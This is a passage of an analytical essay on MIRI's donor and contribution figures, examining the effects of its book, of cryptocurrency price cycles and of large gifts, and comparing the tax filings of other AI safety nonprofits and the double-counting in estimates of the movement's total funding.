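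The end of a six-year gap explains gifts from first-time donors less well than gifts from returning donors, because first-time donors had no earlier giving to resume. Something made them aware of MIRI or made them care more about it, and a bestseller by its founder and its president is an obvious candidate.

But new donors aren't necessarily new readers. Many may have followed MIRI for years but been unable to afford a gift or seen no need for one. They gave about $3,500 each on average, which is a large first gift for someone who has only just heard of an organisation, though a few very large gifts could have raised the average a lot. MIRI didn't report in its recap how its new donors found it, and a short survey like the one in 2014 would help a great deal.

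MIRI also attracted many new donors before its authors published any of the four works. It had 745 contributors in 2017, and MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) counts 637 for 2018. MIRI attributes most of this drop to a 27% fall in the number of new donors. If so, it must have had around 400 new donors in 2017 and 300 in 2018, when it was still mainly a research institute. That makes 195 new donors in a fundraiser look unexceptional, although the earlier figures cover whole years and matching events made small gifts unusually attractive. In one 2018 event, the size of the match depended heavily on the number of donors, and MIRI won over 91% of the matching money with 64 donations.

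### The running count of donors

A rough second measure comes from MIRI's website, which has a running count of everyone who has ever given. Saved copies of the site make it possible to see how quickly the count rose:

| Date of copy | Donors to date | Added since previous copy | Added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 16, 2024 | 4,473 | | |
| November 22, 2024 | 4,488 | 15 | 3.5 |
| October 30, 2025 | 4,596 | 108 | 9.6 |
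| May 1, 2026 | 4,813 | 217 | 36 |
| November 4, 2026 | 4,872 | 59 | 9.6 |

The November 2024 figure comes from MIRI's transparency page and the others from its list of top contributors. MIRI may not count contributors in quite the same way on both pages, and it may update the count irregularly. A person who sent $10 also counts the same as one who sent $10 million.

The op-ed is unlikely to have had a lasting effect, since only 15 people gave for the first time in the four months after July 2024, when MIRI counted 4,473 donors. The op-ed had come out more than a year earlier, so these figures would not show an initial burst of new donors in 2023. But given MIRI's income that year, any such burst must have brought in very little money.

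The interval that includes the book's release is too long to be of much use. MIRI's count rose by 108 between November 2024 and October 2025, but the book was out for only the last six weeks. The interval also includes December 2024, when MIRI invited donations without running a formal fundraiser.

Over the next six months, the count rose by 217, and the fundraiser alone had about 195 new donors. MIRI therefore gained only about 22 in the other five months, from early November to the end of April, although the book was still recent. Almost all the new donors gave while MIRI was running a fundraiser with a match and a deadline, which fits the low income in the 76 days before it.

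After May 2026, MIRI gained 9.6 new donors a month, nearly three times the rate for July to November 2024. Neither period included a December. So the book may have left MIRI with a larger audience that slowly turns into donors. But the difference is about six people a month, and public concern about AI was growing anyway.

### The gifts of early 2026

The case for a large effect depends on the two donors who gave $12.9 million soon after the fundraiser. With the fundraiser and its match, their gifts bring the total MIRI raised after the book to at least $16.3 million, more than it received in any full year except 2021. If the book led to either gift, it greatly improved MIRI's finances.

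According to MIRI, the anonymous donor offered $2.9 million specifically to bring the fundraiser to its goal, so the donor might not have given this money if the fundraiser had already reached it. If the donor is also the 2026 Ethereum investor on MIRI's list of major supporters, cryptocurrency wealth played some part too.

Dustin Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI fits Sacks's account better than anything that happened between 2022 and 2024. Sacks had named Moskovitz as a backer of the "Doomer Industrial Complex", and within months Moskovitz gave MIRI more than Open Philanthropy ever had in a single grant. But the gift came too late to pay for the op-ed or the book. MIRI paid for most of its work from 2022 to 2024 out of savings, much of which came from people who gave in 2020 and 2021, before MIRI made communications its main work.

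Moskovitz also probably knew about the danger before the bestseller came out, since the foundation he funds had supported MIRI from 2016 to 2020. The book could still have mattered by convincing him that MIRI was good at reaching the public. The same may be true of the 155 returning donors, who gave 62% of the money in December. Most of them had presumably known MIRI's views on AI for years, but the book gave them evidence that MIRI could get other people to listen.

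## Did donations to MIRI follow cryptocurrency prices?

Cryptocurrency accounts for about $25 million of the $63.9 million that donors gave MIRI from 2010 to 2025. Almost all of it came in 2013, 2017, 2018 and 2021, during or soon after booms, and two people gave nearly 90% of it. So a few people who got rich from cryptocurrency may have given MIRI a lot when prices were high, while its other donors ignored prices.

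### Why gifts might cluster near price peaks

The simplest reason donations would follow cryptocurrency prices is that rising prices make holders richer, and richer people tend to give more. Someone who bought ether when Ethereum was new might have owned $50,000 of it one year and $5 million the next.

US tax law adds another reason for donations to rise with cryptocurrency prices. Suppose a donor paid $10,000 for coins that are now worth $1 million. If the donor sells them, a 20% federal tax on the $990,000 gain takes $198,000 and leaves $802,000 to give. If the donor gives the coins to a charity instead, nobody pays that tax and the charity gets the full $1 million. A donor who has held the coins for more than a year can usually also deduct their full market value from taxable income, within yearly limits. The benefit grows as the coins' price rises. Fortune's *Bitcoin Charity Donations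 Soared 10 Fold Last Year, Fidelity Says* (2018) described such gifts as partly a way for investors to reduce the tax on their new fortunes.

However, the tax benefit probably had little to do with MIRI's largest gift. MIRI reports that international donors' share of its support rose from 20% in 2016 to 42% in 2017, mostly because of the anonymous $1.01 million ether gift. That donor was therefore outside the United States, and according to MIRI's 2021 announcement, the same person later gave the MKR tokens. Most people abroad pay no US income tax and gain nothing from a US deduction, so wealth is the more likely reason for this donor's gifts.

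Donor-advised funds can delay when donations reach MIRI. A donor can put cryptocurrency into such a fund when prices peak, take the tax deduction immediately, and recommend grants to MIRI over the next ten years. MIRI's income would then not follow prices, even if its donors had all contributed to their funds at the peak.

### What other cryptocurrency holders did

Bitcoin rose from about $1,000 at the start of 2017 to nearly $20,000 that December, then fell below $4,000 by the end of 2018. It reached about $69,000 in November 2021, ended 2022 below $17,000, and first passed $100,000 in December 2024. Ether mostly moved in the same direction, but it didn't pass its 2021 record until August 2025.

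Prices alone don't show how much cryptocurrency people give away. Fidelity Charitable, which manages about 246,000 donor-advised funds, is a useful comparison because its donors support all kinds of causes. It received about $70 million of cryptocurrency in 2017, ten times as much as the year before. CoinDesk's *Fidelity's Charity Arm Raised $28M in Crypto Donations Last Year* (2021) has the figures for 2018 to 2020. Later figures come from Fidelity Charitable's own publications, including its *2025 Giving Report* (2025) and *2026 Giving Report* (2026).

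| Year | All contributions to MIRI | Cryptocurrency given to MIRI | Cryptocurrency given to Fidelity Charitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $5,846,451 | About $2.5 million | About $70 million |
| 2018 | $5,518,515 | About $1.2 million | $30 million |
| 2019 | $4,548,281 | No figure | $13 million |
| 2020 | $7,629,217 | No figure | $28 million |
| 2021 | $25,771,321 | At most $20,584,938 | $331 million |
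| 2022 | $1,598,557 | $1,499 | No figure |
| 2023 | $1,200,992 | $9,582 | About $56 million |
| 2024 | $595,907 | $9,998 | $786 million |
| 2025 | $2,289,956 | $118,510 | $326 million |

MIRI's cryptocurrency figures for 2017 and 2018 are calculated by applying the percentages in its annual reviews to its own totals. The 2021 figure covers all noncash gifts, which could include some shares. From 2022 on, the figures come from MIRI's audits, beginning with its *Independent Auditor's Report* (2024). The audits list donated coins as "donated intangible assets". Fidelity's figure for 2023 is calculated from its statement that receipts rose 14-fold in 2024. Fidelity can't have received much cryptocurrency in 2022, even allowing for rounding, because its figures for the other years add up to slightly more than the $1.6 billion it reports for 2015 to 2025.

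Fidelity Charitable's donors gave more cryptocurrency when prices rose. The Block's *Fidelity Charitable received $28 million in crypto donations in 2020* (2021) quotes the charity's explanation that prices soared at the end of 2020 and left many holders with large gains. Fidelity Charitable's *2022 Giving Report* (2022) likewise links the nearly twelvefold increase in 2021 to rapid appreciation that year.

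Even in this much larger pool of donors, giving follows prices only loosely. Bitcoin cost more during most of 2025 than during most of 2024, but Fidelity's receipts fell by 59%. The Giving Block, a company that processes cryptocurrency donations for charities, had its best year ever in 2025, according to NonProfit PRO's *Crypto Giving Hits $100M*. Donors may respond more to a sudden rise than to a high price, or a few very large gifts may determine Fidelity's totals as well.

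MIRI's contributions moved in the same direction as Fidelity's cryptocurrency receipts every year from 2018 to 2021, then in the opposite direction in 2024 and 2025. Part of the early agreement is a coincidence.

### The boom of 2017 and the fall of 2018

MIRI's best evidence for the cryptocurrency explanation comes from its December fundraisers. In 2017, 66% of the money came as cryptocurrency, mainly bitcoin and ether, according to MIRI. A year later, with prices much lower, only about 6% came from people who held cryptocurrency, as MIRI reported in its review of that fundraiser. Applying these percentages to the totals gives the following split:

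| Fundraiser | Cryptocurrency | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | $1.65 million | $852,000 |
| Late 2018 | $57,000 | $895,000 |

Cryptocurrency therefore accounted for the whole fall between the two fundraisers, while other giving rose slightly. But six people supplied about 90% of the 2017 cryptocurrency: Buterin, two bitcoin investors, and three poker players who matched other people's gifts. Without them, the 2017 fundraiser would have raised about as much as the next one.

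Contributions to MIRI for the whole of 2017 were $3.6 million higher than in 2016. If MIRI received little cryptocurrency in 2016, about $2.5 million of the increase came from cryptocurrency and $750,000 from a larger payment by Open Philanthropy. That leaves an increase of less than $400,000 from all other donors, or about a fifth more than they gave in 2016.

When cryptocurrency prices collapsed in 2018, cryptocurrency gifts to MIRI fell by $1.2 million, or about half, according to its review of the year. Cryptocurrency gifts to Fidelity fell by 57%. MIRI's total contributions fell only 6%, to $5.5 million, because other gifts rose by roughly $500,000 by its own count. That count puts total contributions for 2018 about $400,000 lower than its tax return does.

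Most of the cryptocurrency that MIRI counted in 2018 came from one person. "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2", who lived in Canada, gave $1.02 million through a fund that offered Canadian supporters a tax advantage. Without this gift, MIRI's cryptocurrency receipts would have fallen by more than 90%. MIRI doesn't report the month of the gift, which matters because ether cost several times as much in January 2018 as in December.

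This gift also supports the view that MIRI's list of major donors swaps the years 2017 and 2018 in its entries for two anonymous Ethereum investors. The gift, $529,000 in grants that the Long-Term Future Fund recommended, and $115,000 from the company PokerStars together reduce the part of MIRI's 2018 income without a known source from $3.2 million to about $1.5 million, if MIRI didn't also count any of this money in its fundraiser.

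The noncash line on MIRI's 2018 return omits most of this cryptocurrency money, presumably because the Canadian fund passed the $1.02 million on to MIRI as cash.

### Donors who waited, and a grant that didn't depend on prices

In its review of the disappointing 2019 fundraiser, MIRI reported that some donors had said they were waiting for better ether prices before giving again. This is unusually direct evidence, since donors rarely explain why they haven't given. But some may have used this reason to decline politely, and MIRI listed seven other possible causes without knowing how much each one mattered.

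The Tor Project, a nonprofit that makes software for anonymous web browsing, raised only $33,000 in cryptocurrency in its campaign at the end of 2019. Like MIRI that winter, it blamed prices, saying that the lower value of bitcoin had suppressed donations. Its supporters had no particular reason to care about AI, so price is a more natural explanation for the low total than anything MIRI had done.

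Contributions to MIRI then rose by 68% in 2020, mainly because of a two-year grant that Open Philanthropy made in February. Cryptocurrency prices soared too, but not until the end of the year, so a chart showing MIRI's income and the price of bitcoin both rising in 2020 would be misleading.

### The gifts of May 2021

The two gifts that MIRI announced in May 2021 fit the cryptocurrency explanation very well. Buterin's 1,050 ether were worth about $4,170 each, close to that spring's peak. Both he and the MKR donor had given ether in the 2017 boom, and neither is known to have made a gift of comparable size in between, as we would expect if they were waiting for high prices.

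A boom can explain why people with large cryptocurrency holdings gave in 2021, but they must have already thought well of MIRI's work to choose it over thousands of other charities.

### Why did 2024 bring so little?

Rising cryptocurrency prices did not reliably bring MIRI more money. In 2024, when prices rose, MIRI's donors gave $9,998 in cryptocurrency, $416 more than in 2023, while Fidelity's donors gave 14 times as much as the year before. MIRI's contributions from all sources that year were the lowest since at least 2010.

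MIRI can't have received much cryptocurrency money in 2024, even if some donors sold their coins before giving or gave through a fund, as the Canadian investor did. All the money MIRI received that year came to only 3% of what Buterin and the MKR donor gave in 2021.

Ether's price may partly explain why cryptocurrency donors didn't give more to MIRI in 2024. MIRI's largest cryptocurrency donors mostly made their money from Ethereum, and ether rose that year without reaching its 2021 record, so anyone waiting for a new high would still have been waiting at the end of the year. This doesn't apply to donors who held bitcoin, such as those who gave in December 2017.

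The lack of a fundraiser explains the low total better than it explains the missing cryptocurrency donations. MIRI spent only $22,430 on fundraising in 2024, down from $158,442 in 2023, so it was hardly asking for money even informally. This could well have contributed to the 50% fall in contributions that year. But large cryptocurrency donors had often given without a fundraiser. Of the five known gifts above $500,000 from such donors between 2017 and 2021, only Buterin's first came during one.

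Donors who had already paid for several years of MIRI's spending may have seen no need to give again in 2024, whatever the price of ether. At the end of 2020, MIRI had net assets worth about 15 months of its spending, according to the figures on ProPublica. At the end of 2023, it had nearly three years' worth, largely because of the 2021 gifts. The MKR donor had also already arranged for MIRI to be allowed to spend another $5.6 million in 2025.

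This is a reasonable defence of the claim that a few rich people give during booms, but it makes the claim harder to test, because a boom then brings in money only if MIRI needs it and the right people notice. MIRI received almost no cryptocurrency in 2024 even though prices were high, which is still evidence against a simple link between prices and donations.

### Falling prices in late 2025

MIRI suggested that falling cryptocurrency prices may have hurt its December 2025 fundraiser, because donors with ties to cryptocurrency had given it substantial support during boom years. This is plausible, since the lumens that MIRI owned lost 40% of their value during 2025.

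MIRI nevertheless received nearly twelve times as much cryptocurrency in 2025 as in 2024, according to its audit. The sum was small, and the increase was probably due more to the return of the fundraiser than to the market. Even if all of that cryptocurrency arrived during the 2025 fundraiser, donors gave almost $1.7 million in other forms, about twice as much as in December 2017. The 2017 fundraiser therefore raised more from donors than the 2025 one only because of cryptocurrency.

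The 2025 result looks more consistent with the view that the book raised donations, given that the record it failed to beat had depended on a cryptocurrency boom. The comparison isn't perfect, because some of the 2025 donations could also have come from people who had sold cryptocurrency.

An anonymous donor gave MIRI $2.9 million in January 2026, after cryptocurrency prices had fallen. If the donor was the Ethereum investor on MIRI's list of major contributors, this was the next large gift from a cryptocurrency holder. The donor was responding to a gap in MIRI's fundraiser. People who bought ether very early were still rich after its price fell, so their wealth can explain why they could give but not when they gave.

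### Rich individuals and everyone else

There is fairly strong evidence that a few people with cryptocurrency fortunes gave MIRI large sums during booms. Jed McCaleb's XRP gift in 2013 and the gifts of 2017 and 2021 fit this pattern, and MIRI's donors said in 2019 that they were waiting for better prices. The MKR donor and Buterin alone gave about $22 million. But so few people were involved that a different decision by one of them could have changed the pattern greatly, and MIRI received no comparable gift during the 2024 boom.

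There is much less evidence that prices affect MIRI's donors in general. In 2021, all donors except Buterin and the MKR donor together gave MIRI at most $121,482 in cryptocurrency and other noncash gifts. This is less than the noncash total for 2018, when prices were collapsing, and almost the same as the cryptocurrency total for 2025. If ordinary supporters gave much more during booms, their 2021 total should have been unusually high. The lack of a fundraiser may have reduced their giving, but that would mean the fundraiser affected it more than the price did.

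Small holders also gave when prices were low if MIRI offered them a good enough reason. In a 2018 event, MIRI won most of the matching money through 64 donations, all in ether, but the event brought in only a little over $31,000.

The number of donors followed cryptocurrency prices in 2017, when it rose by 38%, and in 2018, when it fell. But MIRI had slightly more donors in 2014, when bitcoin lost more than half its value, than in 2017. MIRI attributes the high number in 2014 to SVGives, a one-day fundraising event for charities in Silicon Valley.

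## What do the filings of other AI safety nonprofits show?

In 2024, when donors gave MIRI less than $600,000, the research group METR had revenue of $13,639,155, nearly all of it from donations. Comparisons with similar groups like this can help show whether MIRI's low income had to do with MIRI itself or with the field as a whole. But some of these groups' returns are even easier to misread than MIRI's, and the largest gift in the field probably appears in them more than once.

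### Six groups and their public positions

The comparison is useful because the other groups are less pessimistic than MIRI, though two of them also warn the public about extinction. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wants to steer powerful technology "towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks", according to *Future of Life Institute*, a profile on the grant-data site Grantable. In March 2023, a week before Yudkowsky's TIME op-ed, FLI published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months.

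The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is more hopeful in *Center for AI Safety*, its profile on a donation website. It believes AI could benefit the world profoundly if people develop and use it safely. CAIS does research, trains researchers and advocates safety standards. But in May 2023 it organised a one-sentence public statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

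The other four mainly do research or teaching. Redwood Research studies the risk that powerful AI systems will act against human interests, and looks for ways to manage it "while still realizing the benefits of AI", according to its mission statement on Charity Navigator's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. FAR.AI writes on its transparency page that it aims to make AI systems trustworthy and beneficial to society. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they could be. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) wrote on its 2021 tax return that it looks for ways to align machine intelligence and to improve human reasoning. It taught reasoning techniques in four-day workshops and hosted LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky published his 2022 essays.

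If donors mainly rewarded alarm, we would expect MIRI to have done well in 2023 and 2024, followed by FLI and CAIS.

### Contributions from 2019 to 2024

The table has contributions in millions of dollars. A dash marks a year before the group's first return.

| Group | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | 2.38 | 0.48 | 670.53 | 0.02 | 4.87 | 21.14 |
| CAIS | – | – | – | 6.66 | No figure | No figure |
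| METR | – | – | – | – | – | 13.60 |
| Redwood Research | – | – | 13.90 | 11.97 | 9.40 | 0.01 |
| FAR.AI | – | – | – | 1.51 | 7.65 | 23.25 |
| CFAR | No figure | 1.62 | 4.36 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| MIRI | 4.55 | 7.63 | 25.77 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

The figures for three groups come from ProPublica's pages *Future Of Life Institute*, *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* and *Redwood Research Group Inc*. FAR.AI's come from the copy of its 2024 return on Siviq, and CFAR's come from its own return. The CAIS figure is total revenue from Cause IQ, another site that republishes return data.

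FAR.AI's figure for 2022 may be slightly too high because it comes from Schedule A, where the entry may include fees FAR.AI earned as well as contributions. Its Schedule A entry for 2023 is exactly the sum of the two.

The returns of CAIS's funders offer a rough guide to its income in 2023 and 2024. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists $13.0 million in grants from nine organisations over the two years, or about as much per year as CAIS received in 2022. Any direct gifts from individuals would be additional.

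The combined income of FLI, METR, Redwood and FAR.AI rose from $21.9 million in 2023 to $58.0 million in 2024, but these totals overstate the growth in funding. METR's first return accounts for $13.6 million of the increase, and FLI accounts for another $16.3 million, which probably came from an affiliated organisation.

Combined contributions to the remaining two nonprofits, Redwood and FAR.AI, rose 36%, from $17.0 million to $23.3 million, but this rise seems to depend on a single grant. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc* lists $14,420,253 from the National Philanthropic Trust, which manages donor-advised funds. Grantable lists the grant under 2025, but FAR.AI's donor-restricted funds grew by $13.4 million during 2024, so FAR.AI probably recorded it in 2024. Without it, combined contributions would have fallen by 48%.

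The filings provide little evidence that donors in general gave more to these groups in 2024 than in 2023. Whether a group's income rose in a given year depended largely on whether it received a very large grant from one of a few funders. MIRI's figures are weak evidence about donors in general for the same reason.

The comparison rules out one explanation for MIRI's decline, that nobody wanted to fund this kind of work. METR and FAR.AI received $36.9 million in 2024, about 62 times as much as MIRI. Public interest in AI was also very high after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but it evidently wasn't enough to raise MIRI's income while MIRI wasn't asking for money.

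MIRI's bleak tone could explain the difference, since the groups with the most new money in 2024 were calmer. This would count against the charge that sounding alarmed brings in money. But METR and FAR.AI also did technical work, which MIRI had largely stopped doing, and neither had MIRI's large reserves, so either of these could explain the difference too.

Redwood is the best example of why a bad year shouldn't be blamed on tone. It is as measured as FAR.AI, yet its contributions fell from $9.4 million in 2023 to $9,659 in 2024. It began 2024 with net assets worth almost three times what it spent that year, so, much like MIRI, it had little need for new gifts. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving by September 2026. If Redwood records a grant of that size in one year, its reported contributions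 will go from almost nothing to their highest level without any change in how it talks about AI.

The table also provides some evidence that 2021 was an unusually good year for AI safety charities. CFAR's contributions rose by 170%, and its return reports more than $25,000 of noncash gifts but doesn't specify whether they were cryptocurrency. FLI's gain was far larger and certainly came from cryptocurrency. Both increases came before the first of MIRI's four pessimistic publications.

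### FLI and the 2021 token gift

Contributions to FLI rose from $481,825 in 2020 to $670,530,459 in 2021, more than ten times what MIRI received from 2010 to 2025. Nearly all of the 2021 total was a gift from Vitalik Buterin.

Buterin had received a huge quantity of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu (SHIB), along with other tokens. At their peak they were worth over $1 billion on paper. According to MEXC's *Vitalik clarified his relationship with the AI security organization FLI* (2026), a summary of his own account, he quickly exchanged some for ether, which he gave to more conventional charities, and sent half of the SHIB to FLI. His gift to MIRI that spring may well have come from the same windfall.

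FLI booked the tokens at their market value when it received them, but nobody could have sold so many at that price. Its returns list losses on asset sales of $123,558,439 in 2021 and $90,006,069 in 2022. Subtracting both from the 2021 contributions leaves $457 million, about a third less than FLI booked. MIRI lost only about 3% when it sold its MKR tokens.

The gift's real value could be even lower. In 2022, FLI's net assets fell by $60.8 million more than the revenue and expenses on its return can explain. If this was a further fall in the value of its tokens, the gift was ultimately worth about $396 million. Buterin puts it at about $500 million, which appears to be rounded up generously.

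The loss makes the Future of Life Institute's total revenue almost useless as a measure of giving. Total revenue is minus $85.6 million on its 2022 return but $4.4 million in its published accounts for the same year, because the accounts exclude investment losses from that line. Contributions are $21,898 in both.

Buterin, whose gift probably paid for much of FLI's campaigning, now has doubts about that kind of campaigning, which also complicates the idea that FLI's backers were paying it to raise alarm. When he gave, FLI had a broad plan that covered biological and nuclear risks as well as AI, and included promoting peace. It later put cultural and political action first. Buterin worries that large-scale political campaigns can lead to coercive and fragile solutions. He prefers to fund open-source technology that helps people protect themselves, and has recently put about $40 million into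 it.

### Where did FLI's 2025 income come from?

FLI's contributions more than doubled in 2025, to $45,234,659, according to its audited accounts. The audited figures for 2022, 2023 and 2024 match its returns, and Future of Life Institute's *2024 FLI Audited Financials* confirms this for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 figure should therefore be reliable. These audits are in the German parliament's lobby register, which is worth checking for any group that lobbies there.

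The Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes FLI's executive director, gave FLI $45,197,838 in 2025. All other donors together gave $36,821, and FLI reported no fundraising activities that year. FLI's 2025 income therefore reflects how much an affiliate decided to pass on, and is almost no evidence of what the public thought of FLI's message.

The Lightcone Foundation, which gave FLI $45 million, is easy to confuse with Lightcone Infrastructure, the team that runs LessWrong. Lightcone Infrastructure grew out of CFAR, while the Lightcone Foundation belongs to a group of organisations around FLI that also includes the Future of Life Foundation and Future of Life Europe.

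FLI's 2024 contributions show the same pattern. Of the $21,136,620 total, Siviq lists only $86,620 on the line for ordinary gifts. The other $21,050,000 must be on one of the remaining contribution lines, and the line for related organisations is by far the most likely.

This money very probably came from Buterin's SHIB. FLI gave $372,709,520 to other charities in 2022, compared with $9.9 million in 2023. According to Cause IQ, the Future of Life Foundation recorded $25,025,000 in contributions in 2022. Even if all of it came from FLI, almost $348 million remains, enough to cover the 2024 and 2025 transfers five times over. No other known gift to FLI or its affiliates is nearly as large. Confirming the source would require the Lightcone Foundation's own return, which should show when it received its money and could reveal another donor.

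If this is right, FLI's growth from 2022 to 2025 comes mostly from one person's 2021 gift returning in instalments. MIRI kept its MKR gift and booked it once, but FLI apparently sent its own gift to a separate organisation and booked the money again as it came back.

The increase in FLI's contributions from 2022 to 2023 is weak evidence that its open letter calling for a pause attracted donations. Contributions were more than 220 times as high in 2023, but 2022 was so low because FLI had just received the largest gift in its history and hardly needed another. The $4.9 million it received in 2023 was also less than a third of what it spent that year.

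### How one gift becomes several

Each organisation's accounts can be correct while their sum is badly wrong. Suppose a donor gives a charity $1 million in 2021, and the money then moves as follows:

1. The charity records a $1 million contribution in 2021.
2. It grants the money to an affiliate, which records $1 million in 2022.
3. The affiliate grants it back, and the charity records another $1 million in 2025.
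4. The charity passes it to a research group, which also records $1 million in 2025.

Anyone who adds up the contributions on all of these returns gets $4 million, although only $1 million ever came from a donor.

FLI reported contributions totaling $742 million from 2021 to 2025. Subtracting the transfers from affiliates in the last two years and the losses on sales leaves about $462 million.

Charities in the field also commonly make grants to other charities, as in the last step of the example. FLI paid $26.7 million in such grants in 2025, equal to 59% of the contributions it received. In 2024 its recipients included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which received $365,000 to support a university research centre and also makes grants to other groups. FAR.AI passed on $1.46 million in 2024. Grants like these belong in each recipient's income series, but they have to be excluded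 from an estimate of what donors gave to the field.

Adding funders' returns to recipients' returns causes the same problem. The $13.0 million that Grantable found for CAIS should already be in CAIS's own contributions. The dates may not match either. FAR.AI's large grant seems to be in its 2024 return, but the funder lists it under 2025. A fund whose accounting year ends in June would list a grant from autumn 2024 under 2025. Someone who used FAR.AI's return for one year and its funders' returns for the next could count that grant twice and wrongly conclude that FAR.AI had high income in both years.

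It is safer to count money at only one level. To measure what donors gave, a researcher can count the original donors' gifts and ignore every later transfer. To measure what groups could spend, the researcher can use the recipients' returns and subtract grants received from other groups in the sample. The second method is usually easier, because public returns name an organisation's grantees but not its donors.

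### Groups that split, share a return or don't file one

METR's series begins in 2024, but its work began earlier, inside the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit in Berkeley. METR's return reports net assets at the end of 2024 that equal its surplus for the year to the dollar, so it started with no net assets. The return also shows that related organisations paid part of several staff members' salaries. METR's $13.6 million alone is therefore not enough to tell whether donors gave more to this work than in 2023. It would have to be compared with the part of the Alignment Research Center's earlier income that paid for the work.

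A spin-off can also make the parent seem to shrink. Redwood used to run Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers, and its 2022 return lists a head of Constellation operations. Redwood's spending fell by 77% in 2024, most likely because Constellation became independent and took its costs and donors with it. If so, some of the money in Redwood's earlier returns was never for Redwood's own research, and the fall in contributions overstates how much funding that research lost.

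CAIS has a separate lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, with its own tax number. Cause IQ lists $718,870 in contributions to the fund in 2023. These contributions don't appear in CAIS's series, though they may be the gifts most closely connected to public warnings. If CAIS supplied any of the money, adding the income from the two returns would count that part twice.

In other cases one return covers several projects. FAR.AI spent most of 2022 under a fiscal sponsor, and its 2024 return lists a "Fiscally Sponsored Project Director", so it now sponsors another project itself. CFAR's 2021 return includes the forum LessWrong. About three quarters of CFAR's programme spending went to a research category that included LessWrong and a research centre, and only a quarter went to its main workshops. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation received $2.5 million from FLI in 2024 for several sponsored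 projects, including Encode, an advocacy group, and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. Neither project will be easy to find by searching the recipients' names.

Some organisations never file a Form 990 of their own:

- University centres are part of their university's accounts. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which FLI supported through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, belongs to the University of California.
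- British charities file accounts with the Charity Commission, in pounds and often for a different twelve months. Some also have an American arm that does file, so a transfer between the two can appear in both countries.
- Companies don't receive charitable contributions in the usual sense, but they can still do work that donors pay for. FLI's largest contractor in 2024 was Mithril Security, a French company that received $1,452,708 for research on securing AI hardware.

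The six groups in the table are a poor sample of the field. All are American and large enough to attract attention, and most received big institutional grants. A small group that lost its donors and closed would not be among them.

### The billion-dollar totals

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher whose work Sacks cited, has tried to estimate the money behind the whole movement. Fortune reported in November 2025 that she put the sum at more than $1 billion, and that the donors she named included Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In October 2026 she published a total of $2.879 billion, which combines past grants, transfers between affiliates, recommendations and projections.

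Past grants, transfers between affiliates, grant recommendations and projections can't sensibly be added together. A past grant can be counted as income, provided it is counted only once. A transfer between affiliates adds no new income, because the total should already include the donor's original gift. A recommendation, such as one from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, may be paid later, in a different amount, or not at all. A projection is a guess about future income.

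FLI's tokens made up a large part of Weiss-Blatt's earlier figures. In a post copied in *Test Information Space*, a public collection of bookmarks, she warned that two summaries putting the movement's funding at $500 million and $883 million had left out FLI's $665 million. She wrote that the totals with it were closer to $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion.

Leaving out the gift to FLI, the largest in the field, would be a serious omission. The donated cryptocurrency was worth $665 million on paper, but after FLI's reported losses on sales, the gift comes to about $451 million. Using the lower figure brings the two totals to $951 million and $1.33 billion. The smaller total would exceed $1 billion if the gift were counted at its paper value.

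The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, gives an estimate twice as large as Weiss-Blatt's. It claims that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and that another $37.8 billion is publicly pledged. The Pixel Envy blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the New York Post's article on these figures deceptive. Coefficient Giving also funds global health, farm animal welfare and other causes, so its total spending would be a poor measure of spending on AI.

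Even so, the movement isn't small. FLI alone had hundreds of millions of dollars, and Weiss-Blatt has good reason to say that a few people supply much of the money. But a grand total doesn't show when the money was given, so it can't show whether donations rose after a warning. It also reveals little about any one group, since MIRI's contributions over 16 years amount to only about 2% of the $2.879 billion total.

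### Wealth from AI companies

The next large source of money for these groups may be AI companies. Digital Journal's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares, which could be worth about $70 billion, to a new public benefit fund. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their own shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

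Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects wealth from AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. Stan points out that this projection depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. If 1% of the money went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, nearly seven times the combined 2024 contributions to FLI, METR, Redwood and FAR.AI.

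Some of this influence probably already exists. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that much of Jaan Tallinn's and Dustin Moskovitz's wealth is tied to AI. Both invested early in Anthropic. Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI in early 2026 came a few months after the book, but also during a steep rise in the value of AI companies. In 2024, CAIS received $333,333 from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to OpenAI, one of the companies whose products CAIS warns about.

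AI share prices could therefore affect these charities' income much as the price of ether affected MIRI's, with large gifts when prices are high and few when prices fall. Chen asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted had seen the chance of this estimated at 10% and would have guessed higher. Such a fall would reduce Anthropic's $70 billion pledge to $14 billion.

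This influence will be harder to separate from the effect of alarming publications than the influence of cryptocurrency was. The price of ether has little to do with how dangerous AI seems. But when AI systems improve quickly, AI shares tend to rise and warnings about AI become more believable, so donors may have both more money and more reason to give it.

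## How far can yearly figures separate these explanations?

A yearly total shows only how much donors gave. The three explanations for MIRI's income also differ in who should give and when:

| Explanation | Size | Timing | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm brings in money | Rises after each publication, most after the ones with the largest audiences | Within weeks or months | Many new people, giving mostly small amounts |
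| Cryptocurrency prices | Rises and falls with prices | During or soon after booms | People who already hold cryptocurrency |
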